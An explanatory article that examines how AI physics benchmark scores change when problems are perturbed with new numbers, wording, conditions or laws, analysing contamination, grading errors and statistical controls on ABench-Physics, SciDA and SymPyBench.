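# How well AI physics benchmark scores hold up when the problems are changed

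## What a changed physics problem can test

A physics benchmark is a fixed set of physics problems with reference answers that researchers use to score AI systems. The systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and can therefore answer questions and write out solutions. A model's score is the percentage of problems it answers correctly. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and readers tend to take them as a measure of how well the model can do physics.

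That reading assumes the model worked out the answers. Its training text may instead have contained the problems or similar ones. Researchers can investigate this by changing the problems and scoring the model again. The problem as first published is the *original problem*, the change is a *perturbation*, and the changed problem is a *variant*, which has its own correct answer. The *drop* is the score on original problems minus the score on variants, in percentage points.

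### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A program usually grades the answers by comparing each one with an *answer key*, which is either a stored reference answer or another program that computes the right answer from the input values. The difficulty of the comparison depends on the form of the answer. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, offers four options per question, so the grader only has to find the chosen letter in the response. However, blind guessing earns 25%, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes. For numerical answers, the grader needs a tolerance. *ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) accepts any answer within 1% of the reference value, so a key of 200 Hz covers answers from 198 to 202 Hz.

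Formulas are harder to grade, because the same formula can be written in many ways. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, most of them at Yale, check by hand the answers that automatic graders had marked wrong. One problem, from a benchmark called PHYBench, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P with a fourth ball on top. The model answered P/(3√6). The answer key gave √6P/18, which is the same quantity. PHYBench's grader, which measures how much two expressions differ as written, gave the model's answer a score of zero.

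Many benchmarks therefore use a second language model to judge whether two answers are equivalent. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, lists an "equality checker" of this kind on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, alongside the text pattern that picks out multiple-choice letters. Such judges also make mistakes. UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, uses one as part of its grader, and Ansari and colleagues traced 3 of 22 apparent failures on it to the grader.

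An original problem often has several variants, so accuracy can be counted in more than one way. *Average accuracy* is the share of all variants that the model answers correctly. *All-variants accuracy* is the share of original problems for which the model answers every variant correctly. Suppose ten original problems have three variants each, and a model answers 27 of the 30 variants correctly, with its three errors on variants of three different problems. Its average accuracy is 90% and its all-variants accuracy is 70%.

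### What a high score can mean

When GPQA Diamond came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on it. On 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was top of the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models. It scored 96.5%, about seven questions short of a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives a similar figure from a separate run, 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the company now lists the test under "legacy evaluations".

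Only part of GPQA is physics, but tests made up entirely of physics support the same conclusion once their grading has been checked. Ansari and colleagues report corrected scores between 84.8% and 94.6% on three benchmarks of textbook or olympiad problems (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics) for GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all frontier models (those among the most capable of their time). Before the correction, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5% on PHYBench. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because on these three sets the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. A question with a faulty key would have stayed in if the model's answer happened to match that key.

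Scores like these do little to distinguish one strong model from another. They also don't show whether a model would succeed as often on unpublished problems, which is what a user most wants to know. A high score may reflect ability, *contamination* (the presence of benchmark problems or their answers in a model's training data), or both, and the score alone can't show which.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has direct evidence of contamination in GPQA, a science test. The researchers gave a test question to each of four publicly available base models, which are language models before the further training that turns them into assistants, and let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the test, with their options and correct answers, although none of these had been in its input. It reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main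 question set. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, reproduced none of it. Their zeros are weaker evidence of no contamination than the 34.6% is of contamination, because the researchers counted only complete, practically word-for-word matches, and a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it.

It is harder to say how much such exposure adds to a score. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the same ERNIE model reproduced 80.1% of the test and scored 91.21%. When the researchers counted every reproduced problem as wrong, the score fell to 17.21%. This does not mean that the model can solve only 17% of school problems, since the published figures imply that it correctly answered about 92% of the problems it could reproduce and about 86% of the others. Those others may also have been in the training data, so 86% is not a reliable measure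 of its ability either.

Training data can contaminate a benchmark without repeating its questions word for word. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies training items that match a test item in content but not in wording, which the standard filters for removing test items miss. Further training on such items raised models' scores even on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. This matters a good deal for physics because many textbooks use the same few hundred standard problems, so a developer could delete every benchmark question from the training text and still leave the solutions in.

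One response is to write new problems and keep the solutions secret. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes a benchmark of unpublished research-level problems, written by physicists, with answers that are hard to guess, such as arrays of decimal numbers. But a low score on a new problem may only mean that the problem is hard. With a variant of an existing problem, researchers can compare a model's answers on two problems that differ in one known way.

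### Derivation and pattern matching

The comparison is meant to separate derivation from pattern matching. *Derivation* means reaching the answer from the stated laws and conditions, so that the answer changes correctly when they change. *Pattern matching* means applying a solution remembered from similar-looking problems without checking that it fits. Both terms describe behaviour. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that language models remain largely black boxes, and that researchers typically judge their reasoning from what they write. Among the failures they survey is performance that looks adequate but becomes unstable under minor variations of the task, which a single score on a fixed set of problems cannot reveal.

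Changing a problem helps distinguish derivation from pattern matching because the two then predict different answers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains this for mathematics problems. If a small edit alters a question's meaning, a model that relies on memory should repeat the old answer, while a model that reasons should adapt. If a rewording preserves the meaning, a reasoning model should stay correct, but a memorising one may fail. Applied to physics, this means a good reasoner should change its answer when the physics changes and keep it when only the wording does. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) treats indifference to surface changes as a critical attribute of robust reasoning.

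A model can remember the text of a problem or a formula for solving it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation narrowly, as near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen before. This usually succeeds only when the wording of the question has hardly changed. Pattern matching is broader and includes putting new numbers into a remembered formula, which works as long as the formula applies. Physicists do this every day, but careful ones also check that the conditions behind the formula hold.

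Whether language models make that check is in dispute. In the position paper *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) write that models have become good at applying formulas to textbook-like problems but may fall back on memorised solutions on new variants, and that they have a limited grasp of where a formula is valid. The studies the paper cites for fragility under changed wording date from 2022 to 2025. Their age matters because *GSM-SEM* (2026), a mathematics benchmark that generates fresh variants on each run, notes that most tests of this type used older or smaller models, and that the few newer ones tested showed smaller declines.

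### Four kinds of change, worked on one string

Researchers change physics problems in four main ways, and a problem about a vibrating string can show how they differ. In the original problem, a string 0.60 m long is fixed at both ends, and waves travel along it at 240 m/s. The task is to find the string's two lowest vibration frequencies.

The derivation starts from the fact that a wave's speed equals its frequency times its wavelength (v = fλ). On an ideal string, the speed is the same for every wavelength. Both ends are fixed, so a whole number of half wavelengths must fit along its length, which allows wavelengths of 1.20 m, 0.60 m and so on. Dividing the speed of 240 m/s by these two wavelengths gives frequencies of 200 Hz and 400 Hz.

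Textbooks compress this into one formula, f = nv/(2L), where L is the length and n is 1 for the lowest frequency, 2 for the next, and so on. A student or a model is likely to have memorized this formula. It depends on the ends being fixed and the speed being constant, but neither condition is visible in it.

| Kind of change | What stays fixed | What changes | Correct answer for the string | Answer from f = nv/(2L) |
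|---|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Laws, conditions, method | Input values, answer | 220 and 440 Hz | 220 and 440 Hz |
| New text | Laws, conditions, method, answer | Wording, or an added irrelevant detail | 200 and 400 Hz | 200 and 400 Hz |
| New conditions | Laws | A boundary condition or assumption, and with it the method | 100 and 300 Hz | 200 and 400 Hz |
| New laws | The object and its boundary conditions | A law of physics, and with it the method | 200 and 200 Hz | 200 and 400 Hz |

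**New numbers.** If the string is 0.75 m long and the wave speed is 330 m/s, the longest wavelength becomes 1.50 m and the frequencies become 220 and 440 Hz. This is a *numerical variant*, which changes the inputs but keeps the method the same. A model that had memorized only the original answer would still give 200 and 400 Hz, but one that had memorized the formula would be right, as would one that derived the result.

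**New text** leaves the physics unchanged. A researcher might rephrase the question, or add that the string has a mass of 3.0 g. The mass would matter if the problem asked for the wave speed, but the problem already gives the speed. The mass is therefore an *irrelevant detail*, and the remembered formula and the answer of 200 and 400 Hz are still correct. If a model now fails, it may have misidentified the problem or tried to use the mass.

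**New conditions.** The problem can keep the string's original length and wave speed but leave one end free to move up and down, for instance on a light ring around a smooth pole. A free end swings further than any other point nearby, so the string must hold an odd number of quarter wavelengths. The two longest wavelengths are 2.40 m and 0.80 m, which give frequencies of 240/2.40 = 100 Hz and 240/0.80 = 300 Hz. The laws are the same, but the original solution no longer applies, which makes this a *changed-condition variant*.

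The remembered formula gives 200 and 400 Hz here, which is the answer to the original problem. A model could also adapt only partly, finding 100 Hz correctly and then doubling it because the second frequency of a string with fixed ends is twice the first. The grader marks both replies wrong, but it would also mark 110 and 330 Hz wrong, which looks more like an arithmetic slip. The specific wrong answer can therefore be better evidence of pattern matching than the lost point. A right answer is limited evidence against pattern matching, since textbooks also have a formula for a string with one free end.

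**New laws.** Both ends of the string are fixed again, but the wave speed is now 200 per second times the wavelength instead of constant. This is a *counterfactual law*, a stipulated law that differs from the real one. The relation v = fλ still holds, and the fixed ends still allow wavelengths of 1.20 m and 0.60 m. But the waves now travel at 240 m/s and 120 m/s respectively, and dividing each speed by its wavelength gives 200 Hz both times.

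A model that works out 240 m/s for the longest wave and then uses the remembered formula will answer 200 and 400 Hz. The first number is correct, so if the question had asked only for the lowest frequency, derivation and pattern matching would have given the same answer. The variant would not have shown which one the model used, however unusual its physics. Anyone who writes a variant to detect pattern matching has to solve it both properly and with the old formula, and make sure that the results differ.

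## New numbers in the same problem

New numbers are the mildest of the four changes, because a remembered formula still works. Relying on memory should lower a model's score only if the model remembers the original answer or working tied to the original values. Yet every language model tested on ABench-Physics and SciDA, two benchmarks with numerical variants, scored lower with new numbers than with the original ones. The meaning of such a drop depends partly on how the researchers made the variants.

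### From a textbook problem to a template

The usual method is to turn a problem into a template by replacing its numbers with gaps, and to write a short program that computes the answer from whatever numbers fill them. In *SymPyBench*, Imani, Moon and colleagues (2026) describe a largely automatic version of this, developed at Meta. They took openly licensed undergraduate problem sets, extracted the text with character recognition software, and removed problems that relied on a figure, a table or another question.

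A language model, Llama 3.2 90B, then split each remaining problem into five parts: the question, a worked solution, the input variables with their units, the output variables with their expected values, and any physical constants. For a problem about a fan that speeds up from rest to 320 revolutions per minute in 6.00 seconds, the inputs include the final speed and the time, and one expected output is an angular acceleration of 5.58 rad/s². The model replaced the numbers in the question and the solution with named placeholders and wrote three wordings of the question. It also used the worked solution as a guide to write a Python function that calculates the outputs from the inputs.

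A language model can write a wrong function, so the researchers tested each function on the original numbers. For the fan, the function had to return 5.58 rad/s², within a small tolerance. About 88% of problems had working code, and the researchers dropped the rest. The benchmark therefore contains only problems whose solutions a 2024 language model could turn into a short program, which may favour problems with a standard method. The earlier stages removed fewer problems, about 5% for depending on other material, 4.5% for a badly formed structure and 1% mainly for mismatched variables. Imani and colleagues also report that people reviewed every remaining problem.

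To produce a variant, a program draws a new value for each input, typically 20 to 50% away from the original, puts the values into the text and runs the function to get the new answer. One template describes an electric winch that lifts a weight at constant speed. The motor consumes a power equal to current times voltage (IV), and the lifting takes a power equal to weight times distance divided by time (Fd/t). The difference heats the motor's resistance R, so

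R = (IV − Fd/t) / I².

In one variant the motor draws 23.7 A at 128 V and lifts 4,200 N through 6.44 m in 30.7 s. It consumes 3,034 W, of which 881 W goes into lifting, and R is 3.83 Ω. In another it draws 17.4 A at 114 V and lifts 4,760 N through 7.63 m in 19.2 s. Now 1,892 W of the 1,984 W goes into lifting, and R is only 0.30 Ω. (The paper prints 0.31 Ω here, but the code beside it gives 0.304 Ω. With the 1% tolerance of ABench-Physics, a grader using the printed value would reject the correct answer.)

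Units also need checking. The generated code uses Pint, a Python library that attaches units to numbers and converts between them. In the examples Imani and colleagues print, the code removes the units straight after converting the inputs and calculates with bare numbers, although they say Pint enforces consistent units across all numerical operations. Pint would therefore raise no error if the winch function divided by I instead of I². Comparing the result with the original answer would expose the mistake unless the original current was 1 A, because I and I² would then have the same value.

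Some SymPyBench questions offer four formulas to choose from. For these, a language model also wrote the correct answer as a formula, and the researchers compared it with the Python function on usually 20 random sets of inputs. A formula that differs from the function can match it on one set but will hardly ever match it on all 20.

SymPyBench has 15,045 instances, but each is one combination of wording, question format and numbers, so it contains far fewer distinct physics problems. In the published breakdown by topic, mechanics makes up 33.80%, electricity and magnetism 26.76%, modern physics 12.68%, waves 11.27%, thermodynamics 8.45% and optics 7.04%. These percentages match 24, 19, 9, 8, 6 and 5 out of 71, which suggests that the breakdown counts 71 underlying problems, though it may cover only part of the benchmark. Testing a model on a thousand new sets of numbers for the winch problem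 would show how reliably it handles winches, but not how well it handles optics.

### Which numbers a problem allows

Moving every input by a fixed percentage can produce values that make no physical sense. An earlier version of the SymPyBench paper, by Imani, Moon and colleagues (2025), includes a worked example about the electric field inside an atom whose nucleus contains 1.3 protons. The problem was probably about hydrogen, with one proton and an electron 5.29 × 10⁻¹¹ m away, before the program raised the first value by 30% and lowered the second by 37%. The function still returns a field, and the unit check passes because a number of protons has no unit. A model will match the answer key if it just calculates the field, and lose the point if it answers that no such nucleus exists. This example got past a review that, according to the paper, covered every problem.

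Values that are each sensible can also be impossible together. If the second winch lifted its load in 18.0 s instead of 19.2 s, it would need 2,018 W from a motor that consumes 1,984 W, and the function would return a resistance of −0.11 Ω. A program can catch this by rejecting negative resistances.

Other cases leave no such trace. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², and the question is how far it goes in the next 4 s. The standard formula, d = vt − at²/2, correctly gives 48 m. If the values are changed to 16 m/s, 5 m/s² and 5 s, each within 25% of the original, the formula gives 17.5 m, but the car actually stops after 3.2 s, having covered 25.6 m. The formula only holds while the car is moving, so the new numbers have unintentionally turned a numerical variant into a changed-condition variant. The function passed its test on the original numbers, and its new answer has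 the right unit and a believable size. Models will therefore be marked right for inserting the numbers into the formula and wrong for deriving the correct distance.

One safeguard is to have people set the limits, as in *SciDA* (Zhou, Miao and colleagues, 2025), where people did most of the work. *SciDA*, from ByteDance, Peking University and other institutions, contains about 1,000 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Students with competition experience collected the problems from olympiads, training books and university textbooks. A second team kept those that were hard enough and had a numerical answer that depended on the variables. Annotators then marked every number that could change and wrote Python code to calculate the answer. Each variable has a minimum and a maximum based on what it represents, so a proton count could be restricted to values that exist.

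For each round of testing, a program draws every variable independently, with all values in its range equally likely. Independent draws can still cause the error in the car problem, since 16 m/s, 5 m/s² and 5 s are each reasonable on their own for a braking car. Before accepting a problem, the SciDA team ran its code on five sets of values and checked that the results were valid. If one combination in ten were unphysical, all five sets would miss the unphysical combinations 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Even when a set included one, someone would still have to think about the physics to see that 17.5 m was wrong.

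### Scores on ABench-Physics

ABench-Physics, which Zhang and colleagues built at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, has a fixed part of 400 graduate or olympiad-level problems and a second part of 100 moderately difficult problems whose numbers can be changed. For the second part, a program changes the numerical constants in the equations of the worked solution. The researchers released three variants of each of these problems and described the program as still under development. Every question specifies the unit and number of significant figures so that correct answers aren't marked wrong because of their format. In the second part, a model gets credit for a problem only if its answers to all the variants are within the 1% tolerance.

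Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning mode on, solved 75% of the 100 original problems and 53% of the variant sets. OpenAI's o3 fell from 79% to 51%, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking from 71% to 48%, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o from 59% to 39%. Across all 15 models, the mean drop was 22.5 percentage points. The paper reports this as 22.5%, but on average a model lost about a third of its original score.

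Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on superficial pattern matching instead of stable algebra, but the drop is not enough to establish this. The models may have been recalling particular answers or values, but a model could also choose the right method each time and make an arithmetic error. It has three chances to make such an error on a set of variants, compared with one on the original.

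Models are also less likely to have recalled the exact text of the "original" problems in ABench-Physics, because these are already reworded versions of older ones. ABench-Physics used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to rewrite the scenarios of problems taken from textbooks and examination papers. A reviewer then paraphrased each question to reduce its overlap with public training text. A model that answered from memory would have had to recognise the problem despite its new wording, perhaps by its numbers, if the rewriting left those unchanged.

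### Does reinforcement learning reduce the drop?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning makes models more robust to new numbers, but their own table gives this little support. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate example answers. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily for reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before answering. The claim is still plausible, because rewarding correct results on many different problems may train a model to calculate properly.

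OpenAI's o3 had the largest drop of all 15 models, at 28 points. Two other OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, each lost 20 points, but so did GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models. The smallest drop was 19 points, for both GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can work with or without reasoning.

The claim is about relative losses, so it is fairer to divide each drop by the original score. By this measure, seven clear cases of reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, o3, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) lost 30% on average. Five ordinary chat models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max) lost 34%. Most of that small difference comes from Qwen-Max, which lost 48%; without it, the chat models lost 31% on average.

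Comparing related models leaves fewer other differences that could affect the results. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model but trained R1 with much more reinforcement learning. R1's score fell from 77% to 55% and V3's from 70% to 50%, a loss of 28.6% of the original score in each case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 23 points both with and without extended thinking.

One result does fit the claim. The score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's answers, fell from 49% to 22%, the largest relative loss in the table. But this model was also the weakest on the original problems, so the drop may reflect low ability more than its type of training.

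Zhang and colleagues also report two cases in which a model trained with reinforcement learning overtook, on the variants, an instruction-tuned model that had been ahead on the 400 fixed problems. But this compares scores on two different sets of problems. QwQ-32B, for instance, scored 12.5% on the fixed set, against 17.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and 52% on the variants, against Claude's 44%. On the original versions of those 100 problems, QwQ-32B was already ahead, with 73% to Claude's 67%. Most of its gain in rank therefore came from the switch to other problems rather than from the changed numbers.

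The table also covers too few problems to settle the question. With only 100 problems, each drop has a standard error of about 4 points, so a difference like the one between o3's 28-point drop and o1's 20-point drop could easily be chance.

### SciDA's physics scores

SciDA's headline results cover four sciences, but changing the numbers lowered scores less in physics, on average, than overall. Across the 13 models with separate physics scores, the mean drop was 12.9 points in physics and 17.0 points overall. For example, o3 fell from 37.4% to 28.3% in physics, a drop of 9.1 points, and from 52.2% to 36.9% overall, a drop of 15.3 points.

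Much of the gap comes from biology, where o3 fell from 82.3% to 49.7%. Biology had the largest drop in percentage points for all 13 models. Zhou and colleagues, however, say that mathematics declined most, followed by physics, with chemistry and biology less affected. That description fits the weaker models if we measure losses as a share of the original score. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, lost 70% of its physics score and 48% of its biology score. The description doesn't fit o3, which lost 24% of its physics score and 40% of its biology score.

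The researchers drew five sets of values for each problem, and a model's score with new numbers is its mean accuracy over the five rounds. The table's summary column confirms this, because it counts the original score once and the mean five times. For o3 in physics, (37.43 + 5 × 28.32)/6 = 29.84, which is the published figure. The researchers chose five rounds after a trial in which two models answered ten each, judging that more rounds steadied the mean too little to be worth running.

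The percentages fit a test set of 967 problems, 334 of them in physics. So o3 solved 125 physics problems with the original numbers and about 95 in an average round with new ones. ABench-Physics counts a problem as solved only if the model gets it right every time, while SciDA averages the scores from each round. This alone would make SciDA's drops smaller, so o3's drops of 9 points on SciDA and 28 on ABench-Physics aren't directly comparable.

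The table below lists the models that appear in both benchmarks. All figures are percentages except the drops, which are in percentage points and were calculated before rounding. The two teams sometimes used different releases or settings of the same model.

| Model | ABench-Physics: original | ABench-Physics: all three variants right | Drop | SciDA physics: original | SciDA physics: mean of five draws | Drop |
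|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79 | 51 | 28 | 37.4 | 28.3 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77 | 55 | 22 | 37.1 | 26.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 53 | 22 | 38.0 | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| o1 | 75 | 55 | 20 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 9.5 |
| o3-mini | 75 | 55 | 20 | 32.0 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 71 | 48 | 23 | 39.8 | 24.6 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 32.9 | 17.2 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 59 | 39 | 20 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 12.2 |

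The order of the models by size of drop differs a good deal between the two benchmarks. o3 has the largest drop on ABench-Physics and the smallest on SciDA's physics problems, while o3-mini shows nearly the reverse. The benchmarks have different scoring rules, but each set of rules applies to every model, so scoring doesn't obviously explain why these two change places. Differences in the problems and model settings may contribute, as may chance. The size of a drop therefore seems to depend on the test as well as the model, and a ranking of models by robustness on one benchmark shouldn't be expected to hold on another.

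The SciDA results fit the claim about reinforcement learning somewhat better. DeepSeek-R1 lost 29% of its original physics score, and DeepSeek-V3 lost 48%. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, lost 51%.

Zhou and colleagues take their results as a strong sign that contamination is widespread. This is credible because the sources of the physics problems include the International Physics Olympiad and solution manuals to David Griffiths' textbooks, which have circulated for years. Two details of the results fit this explanation less well.

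On the 72 physics problems that SciDA classes as hard, o3 solved 17 with the original numbers and an average of 14.4 with new ones, a relative loss of 15%. On the easy problems, its relative loss was 24%. If models solved the hardest problems mainly from memory, their relative loss should be largest on those problems. The counts are small, though, and some weaker models don't show a smaller loss on hard problems.

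Over 20% of SciDA's problems are original or privately held, contributed by olympiad medallists, coaches and professors, and their share is higher in chemistry and biology. Contamination should matter less for these problems, yet biology had the largest drops in points. Biology also had the highest original scores, so its scores had more room to fall, and its public problems may be unusually well known. Comparing the drops on public and private problems within a single subject would test for contamination more directly than comparing scores on old and new numbers. In physics, it would also help to separate memory from poor arithmetic, since most of the wrong answers that the SciDA team examined outside biology contained calculation errors.

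### Models released since mid-2025

All these scores come from models released by mid-2025. No ABench-Physics or SciDA scores seem to be public for models released in late 2025 or 2026, although a developer may have run the tests without drawing attention to them. The project page for ABench-Physics, Ant Ling's *ABench* (2025), lists the physics problems as released but gives no model scores, and neither does the front page of the code repository, inclusionAI's *ABench*. SymPyBench appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the newest models it tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4, date from the first half of 2025.

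Current models would very probably start from higher scores. Besides the three benchmarks of textbook and olympiad problems, Ansari and colleagues re-graded the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. After the experts corrected or removed faulty material, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on those questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the questions still had their original numbers, so the result doesn't measure how much a 2026 model's score would drop on numerical variants.

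A rerun would also carry a risk that the 2025 tests did not, because the ABench-Physics and SciDA problems have been online since 2025 and newer models may have trained on them. ABench-Physics also released its three variants of each problem, so a small drop in score might only mean that a model had trained on both the original and the variants. SciDA's code can draw new values at any time, so even if a 2026 model's training data included a problem, its method and its original answer, it is very unlikely to have included the answer for the new values.

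## Why scores can fall without memorisation

A model that has never seen the original problems can still score lower on their variants. The scoring rule may be stricter, the arithmetic may be harder, or the answer key may be wrong. Chance or the way researchers choose their problems can also produce a drop. Researchers can use extra measurements, called controls, to find how much of the drop each cause accounts for, but the physics studies ran few of them.

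### Three right answers instead of one

ABench-Physics counts a set of three variants as solved only if every answer is correct, so a model that sometimes makes mistakes will score lower on the sets than on single problems, even if the new numbers don't affect its accuracy. If it has a 75% chance of solving any problem, whatever the numbers, it will get all three variants right 42% of the time (0.75³), a drop of 33 points.

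However, problems differ in difficulty, which makes the drop smaller. In the most extreme case, a model always solves three quarters of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 75% under both rules. A model with an original score of 75% could therefore have an all-variants accuracy anywhere from 42% to 75%, even if the new numbers had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 53% is within this range.

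A beta distribution, a standard way to describe a proportion that varies, covers the cases between these extremes. Here the proportion is p, the model's chance of solving a given problem. The distribution has two parameters, a and b, and the mean of p is a/(a + b). The expected all-variants accuracy for three variants is the mean of p³:

a(a + 1)(a + 2) / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)(a + b + 2)].

With a = 1.875 and b = 0.625, the mean of p is 75% and the formula gives 53%, which is what Gemini scored. A model like this would succeed more than 90% of the time on about 36% of the problems, and less than half the time on about 17% of them.

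Matching one score proves little, because a and b can be chosen to produce it. A better test is to keep the same spread (a + b = 2.5) for the other models in ABench-Physics and change only the mean to match each model's original score. The table gives the results for eight models as percentages.

| Model | Original problems | All three variants: reported | Predicted if all problems are equally hard | Predicted with Gemini's spread |
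|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79 | 51 | 49 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77 | 55 | 46 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 75 | 53 | 42 | 53 (fitted) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 71 | 48 | 36 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 50 | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 59 | 39 | 21 | 32 |
| Qwen-Max | 54 | 28 | 16 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49 | 22 | 12 | 22 |

Of the 14 models other than the fitted one, 12 scored within about 5 points of the prediction. On average, the 14 scored 1 point higher than predicted. A score on 100 problems has a standard error of up to 5 points, so a calculation that assumes the new numbers have no effect fits the results well. o3 deviated most, scoring 8 points below the prediction. Some of that gap may be a real effect, but one gap of this size among 14 models could also be chance.

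The good fit doesn't prove that changing the numbers made no difference to the models' accuracy. Gemini would also have scored 75% and 53% if it could reliably solve 75 of the problems with the original numbers but only 53 of them with any others. Average accuracy on the variants would distinguish the two explanations, because it would be 75% if the numbers made no difference and 53% if they did. Zhang and colleagues don't report that average, or say whether the original counts as one of the three variants. If a model had to solve the original and three further variants to get credit, the same distribution would predict a score of 47%.

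The most direct control is to ask each original question three times and give credit only if all three answers are correct, so that the same rule applies to the originals and the variants. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a similar control for changes of wording, comparing a model's answers to four phrasings of a question with its answers to four word-for-word repeats. Answers to repeats can differ because models normally generate text partly at random, and some variation can remain even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove it. *DynaMath* (2024), a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, also measures how consistently a model answers a repeated question.

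Requiring a model to solve the same problem several times can lower its score by as much as scores fell on ABench-Physics. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of 500 software tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 49.6% of the tasks on average over four repetitions, but only 24% every time, a difference of about 26 points. It failed 28% every time, and its results varied on the remaining 49%. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed only 6% of them all four times.

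The average scores in *SWE-Proof* gave little sign of this, as they varied by no more than about a point between repetitions. A steady average is therefore no evidence that a model answers each question consistently. Imani and colleagues collected five rounds of responses from three models on SymPyBench and call the results stable because accuracy varied little. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy, for example, ranged from 63.6% to 64.7%. These averages also can't show whether the model solved the same problems each time.

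SciDA averages its scores over five rounds, so its drops need another explanation.

### Consistency scores on SymPyBench

SymPyBench reports average accuracy and a form of all-variants accuracy. Imani and colleagues group the variants of each problem, which differ in numbers, wording and question format. The *consistency score* is the share of groups in which a model gets every variant right, and the *complete failure rate* is the share in which it gets every variant wrong. The *confusion rate* is the share in which it gets 40 to 60% of the variants right.

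The table gives these scores and the number of groups each percentage seems to represent. The counts are calculated from the percentages, not taken from the paper. Each model's counts are based on the smallest total number of groups that reproduces all three of its percentages to two decimal places.

| Model | Average accuracy | Consistency score | Complete failure rate | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
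| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.48% | 42.42% (14/33) | 18.18% (6/33) | 6.06% (2/33) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.49% | 34.38% (11/32) | 9.38% (3/32) | 12.50% (4/32) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.17% | 34.92% (22/63) | 9.52% (6/63) | 11.11% (7/63) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.69% | 37.74% (20/53) | 15.09% (8/53) | 11.32% (6/53) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.17% | 28.30% (15/53) | 15.09% (8/53) | 7.55% (4/53) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.73% | 33.33% (11/33) | 18.18% (6/33) | 12.12% (4/33) |
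| Llama 4 Scout | 50.17% | 20.63% (13/63) | 14.29% (9/63) | 19.05% (12/63) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.45% | 17.46% (11/63) | 30.16% (19/63) | 14.29% (9/63) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.44% | 5.66% (3/53) | 41.51% (22/53) | 15.09% (8/53) |

The consistency scores are 11 to 30 points lower than the average accuracies, with a mean gap of 23 points. Neither measure involves a comparison with the original problems, so the gap doesn't show whether the models had memorised them. The mean gap is close to the mean drop of 22.5 points on ABench-Physics, but this is partly a coincidence because the groups contain different kinds of variants. The gap also depends on the number of variants. Under the beta distribution fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro, all-variants accuracy would fall from 53% with three variants to 30% with ten.

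The failure rates support the assumption that difficulty varies a lot between physics problems. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 65% chance of solving each variant, whatever the problem, it would fail every variant in about 4% of groups of three, and in a smaller share of larger groups. It actually failed every variant in 18% of groups. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) reports similar evidence from other sciences. In five repeated runs of a system called Astra Max on 29 tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, scores differed more between tasks than between runs of the same task.

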